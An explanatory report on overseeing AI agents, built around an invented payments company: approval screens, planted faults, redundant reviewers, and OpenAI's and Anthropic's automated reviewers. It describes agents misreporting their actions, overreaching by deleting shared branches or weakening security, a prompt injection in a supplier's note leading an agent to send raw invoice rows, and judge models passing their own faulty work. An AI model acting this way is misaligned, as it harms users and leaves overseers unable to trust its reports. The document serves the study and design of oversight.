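Deciding first achieves little if the clerk decides from the agent's summary. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched people use a Microsoft agent that operates a web browser. One participant read in the agent's log that it had added three items to a shopping cart and believed it, although the browser showed only two.

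The record of an agent's run often contains evidence against its mistake. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 68 of them, the record contained something that contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 60 of those the agents either never mentioned it or noted it and carried on. A reviewer with access to the record would have had a chance to catch the error. However, an AI model did the labelling, and the tasks were questions and programming problems rather than payments.

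Full records are long, so designers still have to decide what to show. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested this with approval requests. In the main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor summary totals only. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks fine on its own.

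One design uses separate software to record what the agent does and which files it uses to create other files. This software never reads the agent's account of its actions. The approval screen quotes the user's original restriction and states the consequence of the action in a sentence or two, for example that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would be sent to the auditor. The screen leaves the reviewer to decide whether that breaks the restriction.

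Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions, half of them on requests that broke the user's restrictions, for 960 decisions in all. Twenty people used each of four screens:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Sound requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
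| Details, the user's restriction and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The last change, which only reorganised that information, reduced unsafe approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but the 95% interval runs from a fall of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8, so it may have had no effect. Where a violation depended on a chain of earlier steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either of the last two screens, so one sentence may be too short to explain such a chain.

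Approvals of sound requests also fell by about six points between the first screen and the last. This matters more in ordinary work, where most requests are sound. If the invented company switched from the first screen to the last and saw the same changes in approval rates and time, it would prevent about 59 escapes a month with the original agent, saving $11,700. But it would also hold up about 570 more sound payments, costing $5,700, and spend another $1,900 on the clerk's time, for a net gain of about $4,100. Using the new screen only for the 1,000 unusual payments would gain about $5,500, because faults are more common there. If the agent made only 20 faults a month, the company would lose about $6,500 by using the new screen for every payment.

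These calculations are rough. The difference in sound approvals was only seven requests out of 120, and the volunteers saw far more unsafe requests than a clerk would, which probably made them more willing to object.

The design also depends on complete and accurate records. Hossain and colleagues tested the recording software separately and found that it detected 89% of violations. When some records were missing, the share it detected of violations that built up over several steps fell from 86% to 64%. A violation that the software misses doesn't appear in the statement of consequences, and the reviewer may trust that statement more than a log. Hossain and colleagues therefore want a further study in which some statements are deliberately wrong.

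### Faster displays and false confidence

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found a related problem when they redesigned their agent's display. The new version listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted, and linked it to the evidence. Twelve people used both versions to judge whether the agent's answers were correct. With the new display, they found errors in about 230 seconds instead of 271, but their accuracy hardly changed, at 77% compared with 73%.

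The published figures imply that people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from people accepting two more correct answers. When they accepted a wrong answer, though, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old one.

These numbers are uncertain because the study had only 12 participants, but the design suggests a reason for them. The researchers based the marks on the agent's own reasoning, so if the agent wrongly concluded that it had met a requirement, the display showed a green tick. The clearer layout made it easier to check whether the agent's account was consistent with itself. In an earlier round of the research, people who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process looked reasonable.

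The approval-screen study found the opposite for confidence, which matched accuracy slightly better on the last screen than with the log. Its screen drew on separate records and gave no verdict, which may explain the contrast, but the tasks also differed. A company testing a new display should count the faults reviewers catch, since speed and confidence can both improve while that number stays the same.

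### Recomputing the result from source documents

Another way to avoid relying on the agent's account is to recalculate the payment. If the supplier has delivered 300 parts at $46 each, the company owes $13,800, and a request for $18,400 is wrong. Software can do this for every payment if it reads the delivery record directly. If it uses the quantity that the agent extracted, it will repeat any mistake in that quantity.

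The clerk then needs to review only mismatches and payments the software can't calculate, such as fees for advice that left no delivery record. The company has to keep its order and delivery records in a form that software can read, and someone has to investigate false alarms when a warehouse records a delivery late. Wang and colleagues judged that checking an agent's beliefs against the outside world would have addressed the error in 43% of the failed runs, and that recording a source for every stored fact would have addressed it in 38%. They did not rerun the agents with these checks.

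Recomputation doesn't help when the shared instruction is wrong, because software that uses an out-of-date price list will confirm the overpayment. Somebody who knows the contracts has to check the list itself, perhaps whenever a contract changes. Ghanem would let only a specification's human owner change it, and suggests planting errors in requirements. The company could put an old price in a test copy of the list and see whether anyone questions it.

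The experiment by Wen and colleagues suggests that training on recomputed or audited results is also safer than training on the clerk's approvals. The company would have to wait longer for these results, since some faults are discovered only when a supplier complains.

### Planted faults

Airports have tested baggage screeners with planted threats for decades. Software inserts a picture of a gun or knife into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag, and the screener finds out afterwards whether they caught it. This practice, called threat image projection, measures how well screeners detect threats and lets them see threats more often.

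The second purpose has some experimental support. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had shown that people miss more targets when targets are rare, and in 2007 they tried several ways to reduce this effect. Most failed, but short periods of practice in which targets were common and people received full feedback reduced misses when targets became rare again. The practice made people more willing to report a target but no better at telling targets from harmless objects, so it can also increase false alarms.

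The payments example shows the trade. When the agent makes only 20 faults a month, the clerk should stop a payment only on evidence 25 times as likely in a faulty payment as in a sound one. Suppose the company plants 190 more faults and treats a missed one as seriously as a real escape. The factor falls to:

(10 ÷ 200) × (9,980 ÷ 210) = 2.4

The clerk will now catch more real faults but also hold up more sound payments. Judged only by average costs, this costs more than it saves, because real faults are no more common than before. It makes sense if the $200 average understates the damage from a rare but very large fraud. Planted faults also can't give the clerk information that is missing from the screen.

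Reviewing 190 planted payments takes about three hours a month, and somebody has to make them convincing. One way to do this is to alter the machine's real output slightly. In an experiment described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, investigators secretly shifted 30% of an AI's mammogram ratings by one category before six radiologists saw them. A company could similarly change one account number in an otherwise sound payment. The release software must block the planted payment even if the clerk approves it. Staff should know that tests occur, or they may reasonably see them as a trap.

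Ghanem recommends tracking the catch rate on planted faults over time and comparing how often the reviewer objects with how often the agent is known to be wrong. A reviewer who never objects to an agent with a known fault rate is not checking its work. The planted faults also need to change regularly, because a reviewer who learns to recognise them can pass the test without getting better at the job.

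### Review as a limited budget

Every request uses some of a reviewer's limited attention. In Turan's simulation, sending every action to the reviewer was never the safest choice. When the reviewer could do 10 reviews before fatigue set in, the best policy sent 64% of actions to review and let through 56% of the dangerous actions, compared with 69% when every action went to review. With a capacity of 50 reviews, the best policy sent 72% and let through 22%, compared with 39%.

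Sending fewer requests also made it harder for an attacker to tire the reviewer out. An attacker who hid one malicious action behind 50 harmless ones succeeded 40% of the time under a policy that sent 88% of harmless actions for review. Under a policy that sent 26%, the attack only began to succeed at about 100 harmless actions. At about 250, the two policies were equally vulnerable.

These results depend on several assumptions besides the shape of the fatigue curve. A tired reviewer never recovers. The model also treats all faults as equally easy to catch, which leaves out shared error altogether. Choosing the riskiest actions for review finds those most likely to be faulty, but the reviewer may be unable to recognise those faults. A better measure is:

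value of a review = chance of a fault × chance that the reviewer catches it × loss avoided − cost of the review

Since the update that cut the agent's faults on routine payments, checking those payments costs more than it saves. Checking an unusual payment still saves $8, even though the clerk catches only 40% of the agent's faults on such payments. If phoning the supplier raises the share caught to 95%, the call saves another $11 and costs $4 for six minutes.

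The clerk could therefore stop checking routine payments and instead phone about every unusual one. All nine routine faults would get through, along with five unusual ones, for a total of 14 instead of 61. With the original agent, the same change would have raised the total from 69 to 95, made up of 90 routine faults and five unusual ones.

The company should still audit a random sample of the routine payments. Ghanem predicts that when volume is high, auditing a sample of tightly limited automatic actions will catch more faults than approving each one, but offers this as a hypothesis to test.

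### Measuring dependence in use

A company can estimate its coincident-failure ratio from the agent's own faults and a set of planted ones. The following procedure adapts Ghanem's to payments:

1. Choose an auditor who will decide which payments are faulty from contracts, delivery records and suppliers' statements, without seeing the clerk's decisions or the agent's notes.
2. Give the auditor a random sample of the payments that the agent prepared, including those the clerk rejected. If the sample contained only released payments, the clerk would appear to have missed every fault.
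3. Ask staff who have not seen the agent's faults to make the planted ones, and spread them across routine and unusual payments in the usual proportions. Put them in the clerk's ordinary queue with release blocked.
4. Work out the clerk's miss rate on each set, and divide the rate for the agent's faults by the rate for the planted ones.
5. Repeat the calculation for each kind of payment or fault.
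6. Measure again whenever the agent, the screen or the clerk's own AI assistant changes.

Suppose the auditor checks 1,000 payments and finds 19 faults, of which the clerk released seven, or 37%. The clerk also released 15 of 100 planted faults. The ratio of the two release rates is 37% ÷ 15%, or about 2.5. But with so few faults, the 95% interval runs from about 1.2 to 5.2, so the dependence could be slight or severe.

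The range is wide mainly because the audit finds so few of the agent's own faults. Even with an unlimited number of planted faults, it would still run from 1.4 to 4.4. If the auditor checked all 10,000 payments and found 190 faults, of which the clerk had released 69, and the clerk also released 60 of 400 planted faults, the range would be about 1.8 to 3.3. But at five minutes per payment, that audit would take 833 hours, compared with 83 for a sample of 1,000. The problem gets worse as the agent improves, because if it made 20 faults a month, a sample of that size would contain only about two.

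The company can combine several months' results if nothing important has changed. It can also audit more of the unusual payments, where 500 checks would find about 50 faults, and weight the results to match the real mix of payments. A third option is to show clerks the agent's known past faults again. This takes little work, but it leaves out the faults that nobody noticed, so the ratio will probably look too low.

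Separate results for each kind of payment need still more data, but they help the company choose a remedy. In the original example, the clerk misses 60% of faults in unusual payments and 10% in routine ones, whether the agent made the faults or someone planted them. The ratio is therefore 1 within each group, although it is 2.4 overall. Hiding the agent's answer would not help this clerk, who needs a better way to check unusual payments. If the clerk instead missed 60% of the agent's faults in unusual payments but only 30% of the planted ones, something besides the difficulty of those payments would be affecting the miss rate. The company could then hide the agent's answer on a random half of the unusual payments and see whether the gap narrows.

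## Whether more reviewers, human or machine, restore the protection

A company whose clerk misses too many of the agent's faults might add a second reviewer. If each reviewer misses 15% of faults and they fail independently, both will miss only about 2%. But the second reviewer may miss the same faults as the first, and knowing someone else is checking may make both less careful.

### A second person

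Social loafing is people's tendency to put less effort into a shared task than into one they do alone. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two experiments in which people monitored an automated system while doing other tasks, either alone or with a partner who monitored the same system. Participants who expected only the team's result to count made fewer checks and found 25% fewer of the automation's failures than people working alone. The partners' combined results were no better than one person's. Participants who expected feedback on their own performance checked about as much as people working alone, and their teams found more failures than individuals did.

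Payment reviewers usually work one after the other, as in a bank's maker-checker procedure. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) tested this arrangement with a simulation of mammogram reading in which targets were rare. In each of two experiments, about 20 people searched alone and 40 worked in pairs. When second inspectors could not see the first inspectors' marks, nobody seemed to reduce their effort. The pairs found more targets than people working alone, but also raised more false alarms. When second inspectors could see the marks, they spent less time searching than the first inspectors, though the pairs still found more targets than individuals.

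The first checker's reputation may matter too. Cymek describes an earlier experiment in which people proofread a document that someone else had already checked. They spent less time and missed more errors when they followed a highly reliable checker, but not when they followed a less reliable one.

A machine partner may have a similar effect. In the experiment reported in *Lean back or lean in?*, people inspected products for defects either alone or with a robot. Those with a robot "looked for defects less attentively", according to The Psychologist, although they believed they had taken responsibility for the task. The experiment was a single session, so it can't show what happens after months of working together.

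Suppose the invented company hires a second clerk with the same weaknesses as the first, who misses 10% of faults in routine payments and 60% in unusual ones. A payment now needs both clerks' approval. With the original agent's 190 faults, the results would be:

| Arrangement | Escapes |
|---|---|
| One clerk | 69 |
| Two clerks, as predicted from their 15% average miss rate | 4 |
| Two clerks, both working as hard as one does alone | 37 |
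| Two clerks, each catching a quarter fewer faults | 59 |

At full effort, the second clerk prevents 32 escapes worth $6,400, which barely covers the clerk's pay. If both clerks relax as much as the participants in the monitoring experiments did, the second prevents only about ten. The company would do better to have the second clerk check only the unusual payments. Checking those would prevent 24 of the 32 escapes in a tenth of the time. The company should also hide the first clerk's decision from the second and give each clerk feedback on their own results.

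### Sagan's argument that redundancy can backfire

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear facilities. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this could make the facilities less secure, for three reasons. The first is common-mode error, a fault that makes several safeguards fail together, as when an extra guard works for the attackers and helps them past the others. The second is social shirking, where guards do less because they expect colleagues to cover for them. The third is overcompensation, where an organisation takes greater risks because it feels better protected.

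When two clerks staff a review gate, a forged letter may deceive both, each may rely on the other, and the company may raise the agent's spending limit because two people now check its work.

*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated a simple security system as it gained guards. The results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. Common-mode error could make the system less secure, and shirking wasted effort and made common-mode error worse. The third, overcompensation, did not make the system backfire. A simulation can show that these mechanisms are possible, but not how strong they are at a real power plant.

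Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, argued that an earlier *Risk Analysis* article, apparently Sagan's, had overemphasised the pitfalls of redundancy. Yellman divided related failures into those where one failure causes another and those with a common external cause. The distinction helps in choosing a remedy. If the second clerk relaxes after seeing the first clerk's approval, the company can hide that approval. If a forged letter deceives both clerks, hiding the approval won't help, and one of them needs different evidence.

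Sagan's argument doesn't show that a second reviewer usually does harm. Cymek's pairs outperformed individuals in both experiments, even when the second inspector put in less effort. But the evidence suggests that a second reviewer with the same information adds much less than the multiplication predicts.

### How automated reviewers decide

Since early 2026, the makers of two leading coding agents have offered automated reviewers that can replace most human approvals. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) describe OpenAI's version in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*. OpenAI's agent, Codex, can act freely inside a sandbox but must request permission for anything outside it. A second AI agent approves or denies each request based on what the user wanted, the surrounding environment, the security policy and the likely effects. OpenAI separates acting from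 reviewing because an agent trained to finish a task may treat an approval step as an obstacle to get around.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate how this works inside OpenAI by following 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and refused seven. After four of the refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. Under manual approval, the user would have had to answer all 720 requests.

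The seven refusals don't show how many faulty actions the reviewer approved, so OpenAI also tested it on synthetic cases in which an agent went further than its user had asked, for example by weakening security settings or doing something irreversible. The reviewer refused 90.3% of them. Assuming all seven refusals were correct, it would have missed about one faulty action among the 10,000 if it catches real faults at the same rate, or seven if it catches only half of them.

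Anthropic's auto mode for Claude Code reviews only some actions before they run. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, actions that only read information go ahead, as do edits to files in the user's project, which the user can inspect and undo later. Most other actions go to a classifier, a language model that decides whether to block them. A fast first stage gives a yes-or-no answer and is biased towards blocking. If it decides to block the action, a second stage reasons through the case before making the final decision.

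The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools returned. For example, a user might ask Claude Code to "clean up old branches" (old lines of work on a program), and the agent might try to delete the branches stored on a shared server. The classifier compares the request with the command, without the agent's reasons for thinking the deletion was fine. It blocks the deletion because the request was vague, the deletion is irreversible, and the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

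Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from its classifier so that they can't persuade it, and withholds tool results because they may contain text planted by an attacker. When its engineers included both, the classifier was worse at catching overreaching actions. When they withheld the user's messages along with the explanations and tool results, it missed the fewest faults but blocked things that users had plainly requested. OpenAI's post does not mention hiding the agent's text from its reviewer.

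Withholding information also limits what the classifier can check. If the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't distinguish a job number the agent looked up from one it made up. Anthropic has since given the classifier some facts that don't come from the agent's account, such as whether a command would discard unsaved work.

Anthropic published results for the fast stage alone and for both stages together:

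| Test | Fast stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions by employees, wrongly blocked (10,000 actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overreaching actions, missed (52 actions) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to send data outside, missed (1,000 attempts) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false alarms but lets more faults through, the same trade-off that a human reviewer faces. The test had only 52 real cases, so the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. It also leaves out faults that nobody noticed, because the cases were actions that an employee had refused or somebody had flagged later.

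In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had approved. A request to tidy up a proposed code change, for example, doesn't give permission to overwrite the project's history.

Both companies' reviewers can also be misled into approving actions they should refuse. In tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, planted instructions succeeded in 5.83% of attempts against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review on, compared with 19.03% when the model had full access and no reviewer. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But the average success rate against Claude models was 0.09% even with permission checks off, so the difference between the companies reflects the agents more than their reviewers. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

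### Do different models make different mistakes?

An automated reviewer doesn't get tired, but it may misunderstand the same things as the agent. The repeat of Knight and Leveson's experiment showed that different coding agents often fail on the same inputs. Other researchers have measured this overlap across many more models and tasks.

Two accurate models will agree on most questions simply because both are right, so a useful measure has to separate this agreement from shared mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed one called CAPA, for chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement. It has the same form as Fleiss' kappa, but here chance agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracy would give the same answer. Suppose each model answers 80% of four-option questions correctly. By chance, both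 would be right 64% of the time, and both would pick the same wrong answer 0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 3, or 1.3%, of the time. If the models actually agree on 75% of questions, then:

CAPA = (0.75 − 0.653) ÷ (1 − 0.653) = 0.28

Two models that give different wrong answers count as disagreeing. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to every option, so two models that narrowly prefer different answers still count as fairly similar.

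Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and harder questions explained little of this trend. In a separate test, nine models judged other models' answers without an answer key, and all nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after adjustment for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rated a smaller Qwen model 71% correct and a Llama model 67%, although the Llama model was more accurate. The study can't show what causes the similarity, and it measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions.

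Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Across 71 models on one public leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if the models had picked wrong answers at random. Across 349 models on another, the average was 42%, compared with 13%. The rate was higher for models from the same company, and also for more accurate models, even from different companies. This rate is especially relevant to a review gate because a reviewer that makes a different mistake from the agent will still disagree with it.

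Newer models still make many of the same errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses to each of 400 prompts. The models were right 91% to 93% of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.56, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means they always erred together. Errors were about as correlated among leading models from different companies as among three of Google's models. Between leading models and small ones that anyone can download, the correlation was only 0.07.

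Some of this overlap may come from errors in the answer keys. If a key is wrong, every model that answers correctly appears to make the same mistake. This affects accurate models most because they make few real errors. It could inflate the results in all three studies, though probably not enough to explain an overlap this large.

If two reviewers miss shares m₁ and m₂ of the faults, and r is the correlation between their misses, then:

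chance that both miss = m₁m₂ + r√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

Suppose that the error rates and correlations measured by Hossain, Yousefi and Lim also applied to reviewing the 190 faulty payments, and that both reviewers had to approve a payment:

| Reviewers | Escapes |
|---|---|
| One leading model (misses 8%) | 15 |
| Two leading models, if independent | 1 |
| Two leading models, correlation 0.56 | 9 |
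| A leading model and a small one that misses 34%, correlation 0.07 | 7 |

The weaker second reviewer stops more of the faults that matter because its mistakes are different. But if it is wrong as often about sound payments as about faulty ones, it will hold up about 3,300 sound payments a month, too many for a company to accept. The same problem appears in the study, where a majority vote of the three leading models was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for a mix of leading and small models.

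Adding reviewers similar to the existing ones helps less and less. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one statement followed from another. Their errors overlapped so much that the panel was worth about 2.2 independent judges. The panel got 72.0% of cases right, while the best single model got 71.8%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

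The same calculation for human annotators gave about 5.8 independent judges. However, the correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, which probably makes people's errors look more scattered than they are. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) also suggests that models' errors are more alike than people's. On 568 forecasting questions, the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

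### Models that judge their own work

An agent and its reviewer should share the most errors when the same model does both jobs. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had models judge whether answers met requirements that code could verify, such as passing a particular software test. Most judges were more likely to pass a failed program if they had written it. In the most extreme case, GPT-5 wrongly passed its own failures 20 times as often as those of unrelated models. In a test of instruction following, a vote among five model families reduced this self-preference but did not remove it.

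A model that approves its own faulty program may be showing favouritism, or it may have misunderstood the problem both when writing and when judging. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) tried to separate the two explanations by using models of similar ability for comparison. Self-preference almost disappeared on one set of mathematics problems, but 7 of 11 models still showed it on a broad multiple-choice test. Pombal and colleagues also found some self-preference after adjusting for difficulty and the judge's skill, so shared difficulty probably explains much of the effect but not all.

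A faulty action escapes either way, but the remedies differ. Hiding who wrote an action might reduce favouritism, but it can't correct a misunderstanding.

Where the review happens also matters. In Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), *Self-Attribution Bias*, models rated an action as safer or more correct when it appeared in their own earlier turn of a conversation than when a user presented the same action in a new one. Telling a model that it had written the action had little effect by itself. In one test, a model scored a working program higher than a faulty one 99% of the time when it rated the code in a new conversation, but 89% of the time when it rated the code in the same response that produced it.

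Khullar and colleagues found that the bias was weaker when models judged actions they had not generated. A company that tests its reviewer only on a fixed set of examples may therefore overestimate how well the reviewer will monitor its own actions. OpenAI and Anthropic both use a separate model call for review, which should avoid much of this bias but does not make the reviewer's knowledge any different from the agent's.

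### Independent assurance or human assurance

If agent and reviewer share errors, the company needs a reviewer that makes different errors, and that reviewer need not be a person. Ghanem accepts this objection to the usual case for human oversight. In the 2025 AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the American defence research agency DARPA, automated systems working without human help found 54 of 63 planted security flaws, and judges accepted their repairs for 68% of the flaws they found. Success was fairly easy to define in this contest, which makes automated checking much easier.

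Fixed rules and formal proofs are more independent than a second language model because they don't depend on what a model learned from its training text. A formal proof shows mathematically that a program has a stated property for every input the proof covers. For the payments system, a proof might show that no sequence of the agent's commands can send money without the clerk's approval, but it could not show that the supplier had delivered the goods. Ghanem gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system, whose proof relies on its written specification and on assumptions about the hardware and other software.

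| Check | A fault it can catch | A fault it would let through |
|---|---|---|
| A second model that reads the invoice itself | The agent misread the amount | A forged letter fools both models |
| A fixed rule | The same invoice number appears twice | The buyer wanted to withhold payment |
| A formal proof | A route around the approval step | The clerk approves the wrong account |
| The person who negotiated the price | The price list is out of date | An error in a payment that person never sees |

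A small experiment by Zietsman (2026) illustrates how testing against a written rule can work better than adding another model. Four AI reviewers examined five short programs, each of which broke one specialist convention that the reviewers hadn't been given. All four missed a mistake about which medical code may serve as a patient's main diagnosis in all five attempts. Three also missed a mistake about aircraft fuel reserves every time, but Google's Gemini always caught it. Automatic tests that spelled out the conventions caught all five violations.

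The comparison favours the tests, because the experimenter wrote them knowing where the faults were. A company would have to think of a rule before it could write a test for it. In an earlier version of the experiment, the programs' descriptions accidentally stated the conventions, which gave the AI reviewers something to check against. A company can give its AI reviewer the same help by supplying the contract or policy that applies to each action.

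### What is left for people

Ghanem argues that three jobs remain for people even when machines do most of the checking. Someone must decide what the system ought to do, because rules, models and proofs can only check an action against a stated requirement. The purchasing manager may be wrong about the price the company agreed, but has the authority to settle the question.

Someone must also be responsible for the result. Current law and governance rules assign that responsibility to people and organisations, not software. Ghanem acknowledges that a country could choose different rules, so this part of the argument depends on legal arrangements rather than a special human ability.

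Someone outside the system must be able to shut it down, because an attack that compromises the agent may also compromise the models that check it. A simple program could trigger the shutdown, for example when payments to new accounts exceed a daily limit. A person would still have to choose the limit and take responsibility for relying on it.

None of these jobs requires a person to approve every action. A manager could maintain the price list, a director could answer for the payments system, and an administrator could have the power to revoke the agent's credentials, while software reviewed the 10,000 payments.

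But a company can't always decide in advance what it wants. If the buyer starts a dispute with a supplier this morning, no written rule will cover it when the agent prepares a payment this afternoon. Auto mode's misses were often of this kind, where the classifier detected the danger but was wrong about what the user had agreed to. Such actions require asking the person who knows, and a review gate is one way to do that.

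OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledge limits to what their automated reviewers can replace. Trębacz and colleagues write that OpenAI's Auto-review does not guarantee security and does not protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions. It reviews only actions that leave the sandbox. Anthropic considers auto mode a large improvement for people who would otherwise skip all checks, but arguably worse for someone who carefully approves every action. Auto mode's classifier is designed never to approve some actions, such as sending secrets outside the organisation. A user who wants to take one of these actions must switch modes or run the command personally.

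Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, but that is hard to do if they wait for the automated reviewer to involve them. In OpenAI's illustration, the user heard about three of 720 actions, and the reviewer had already refused all three. A faulty action among the 713 it approved would have gone ahead without anyone seeing it. To catch the automated reviewer's confident mistakes, a company has to choose in advance which actions need human review, such as every change to a live database, and send those to a person regardless of what the reviewer decides.
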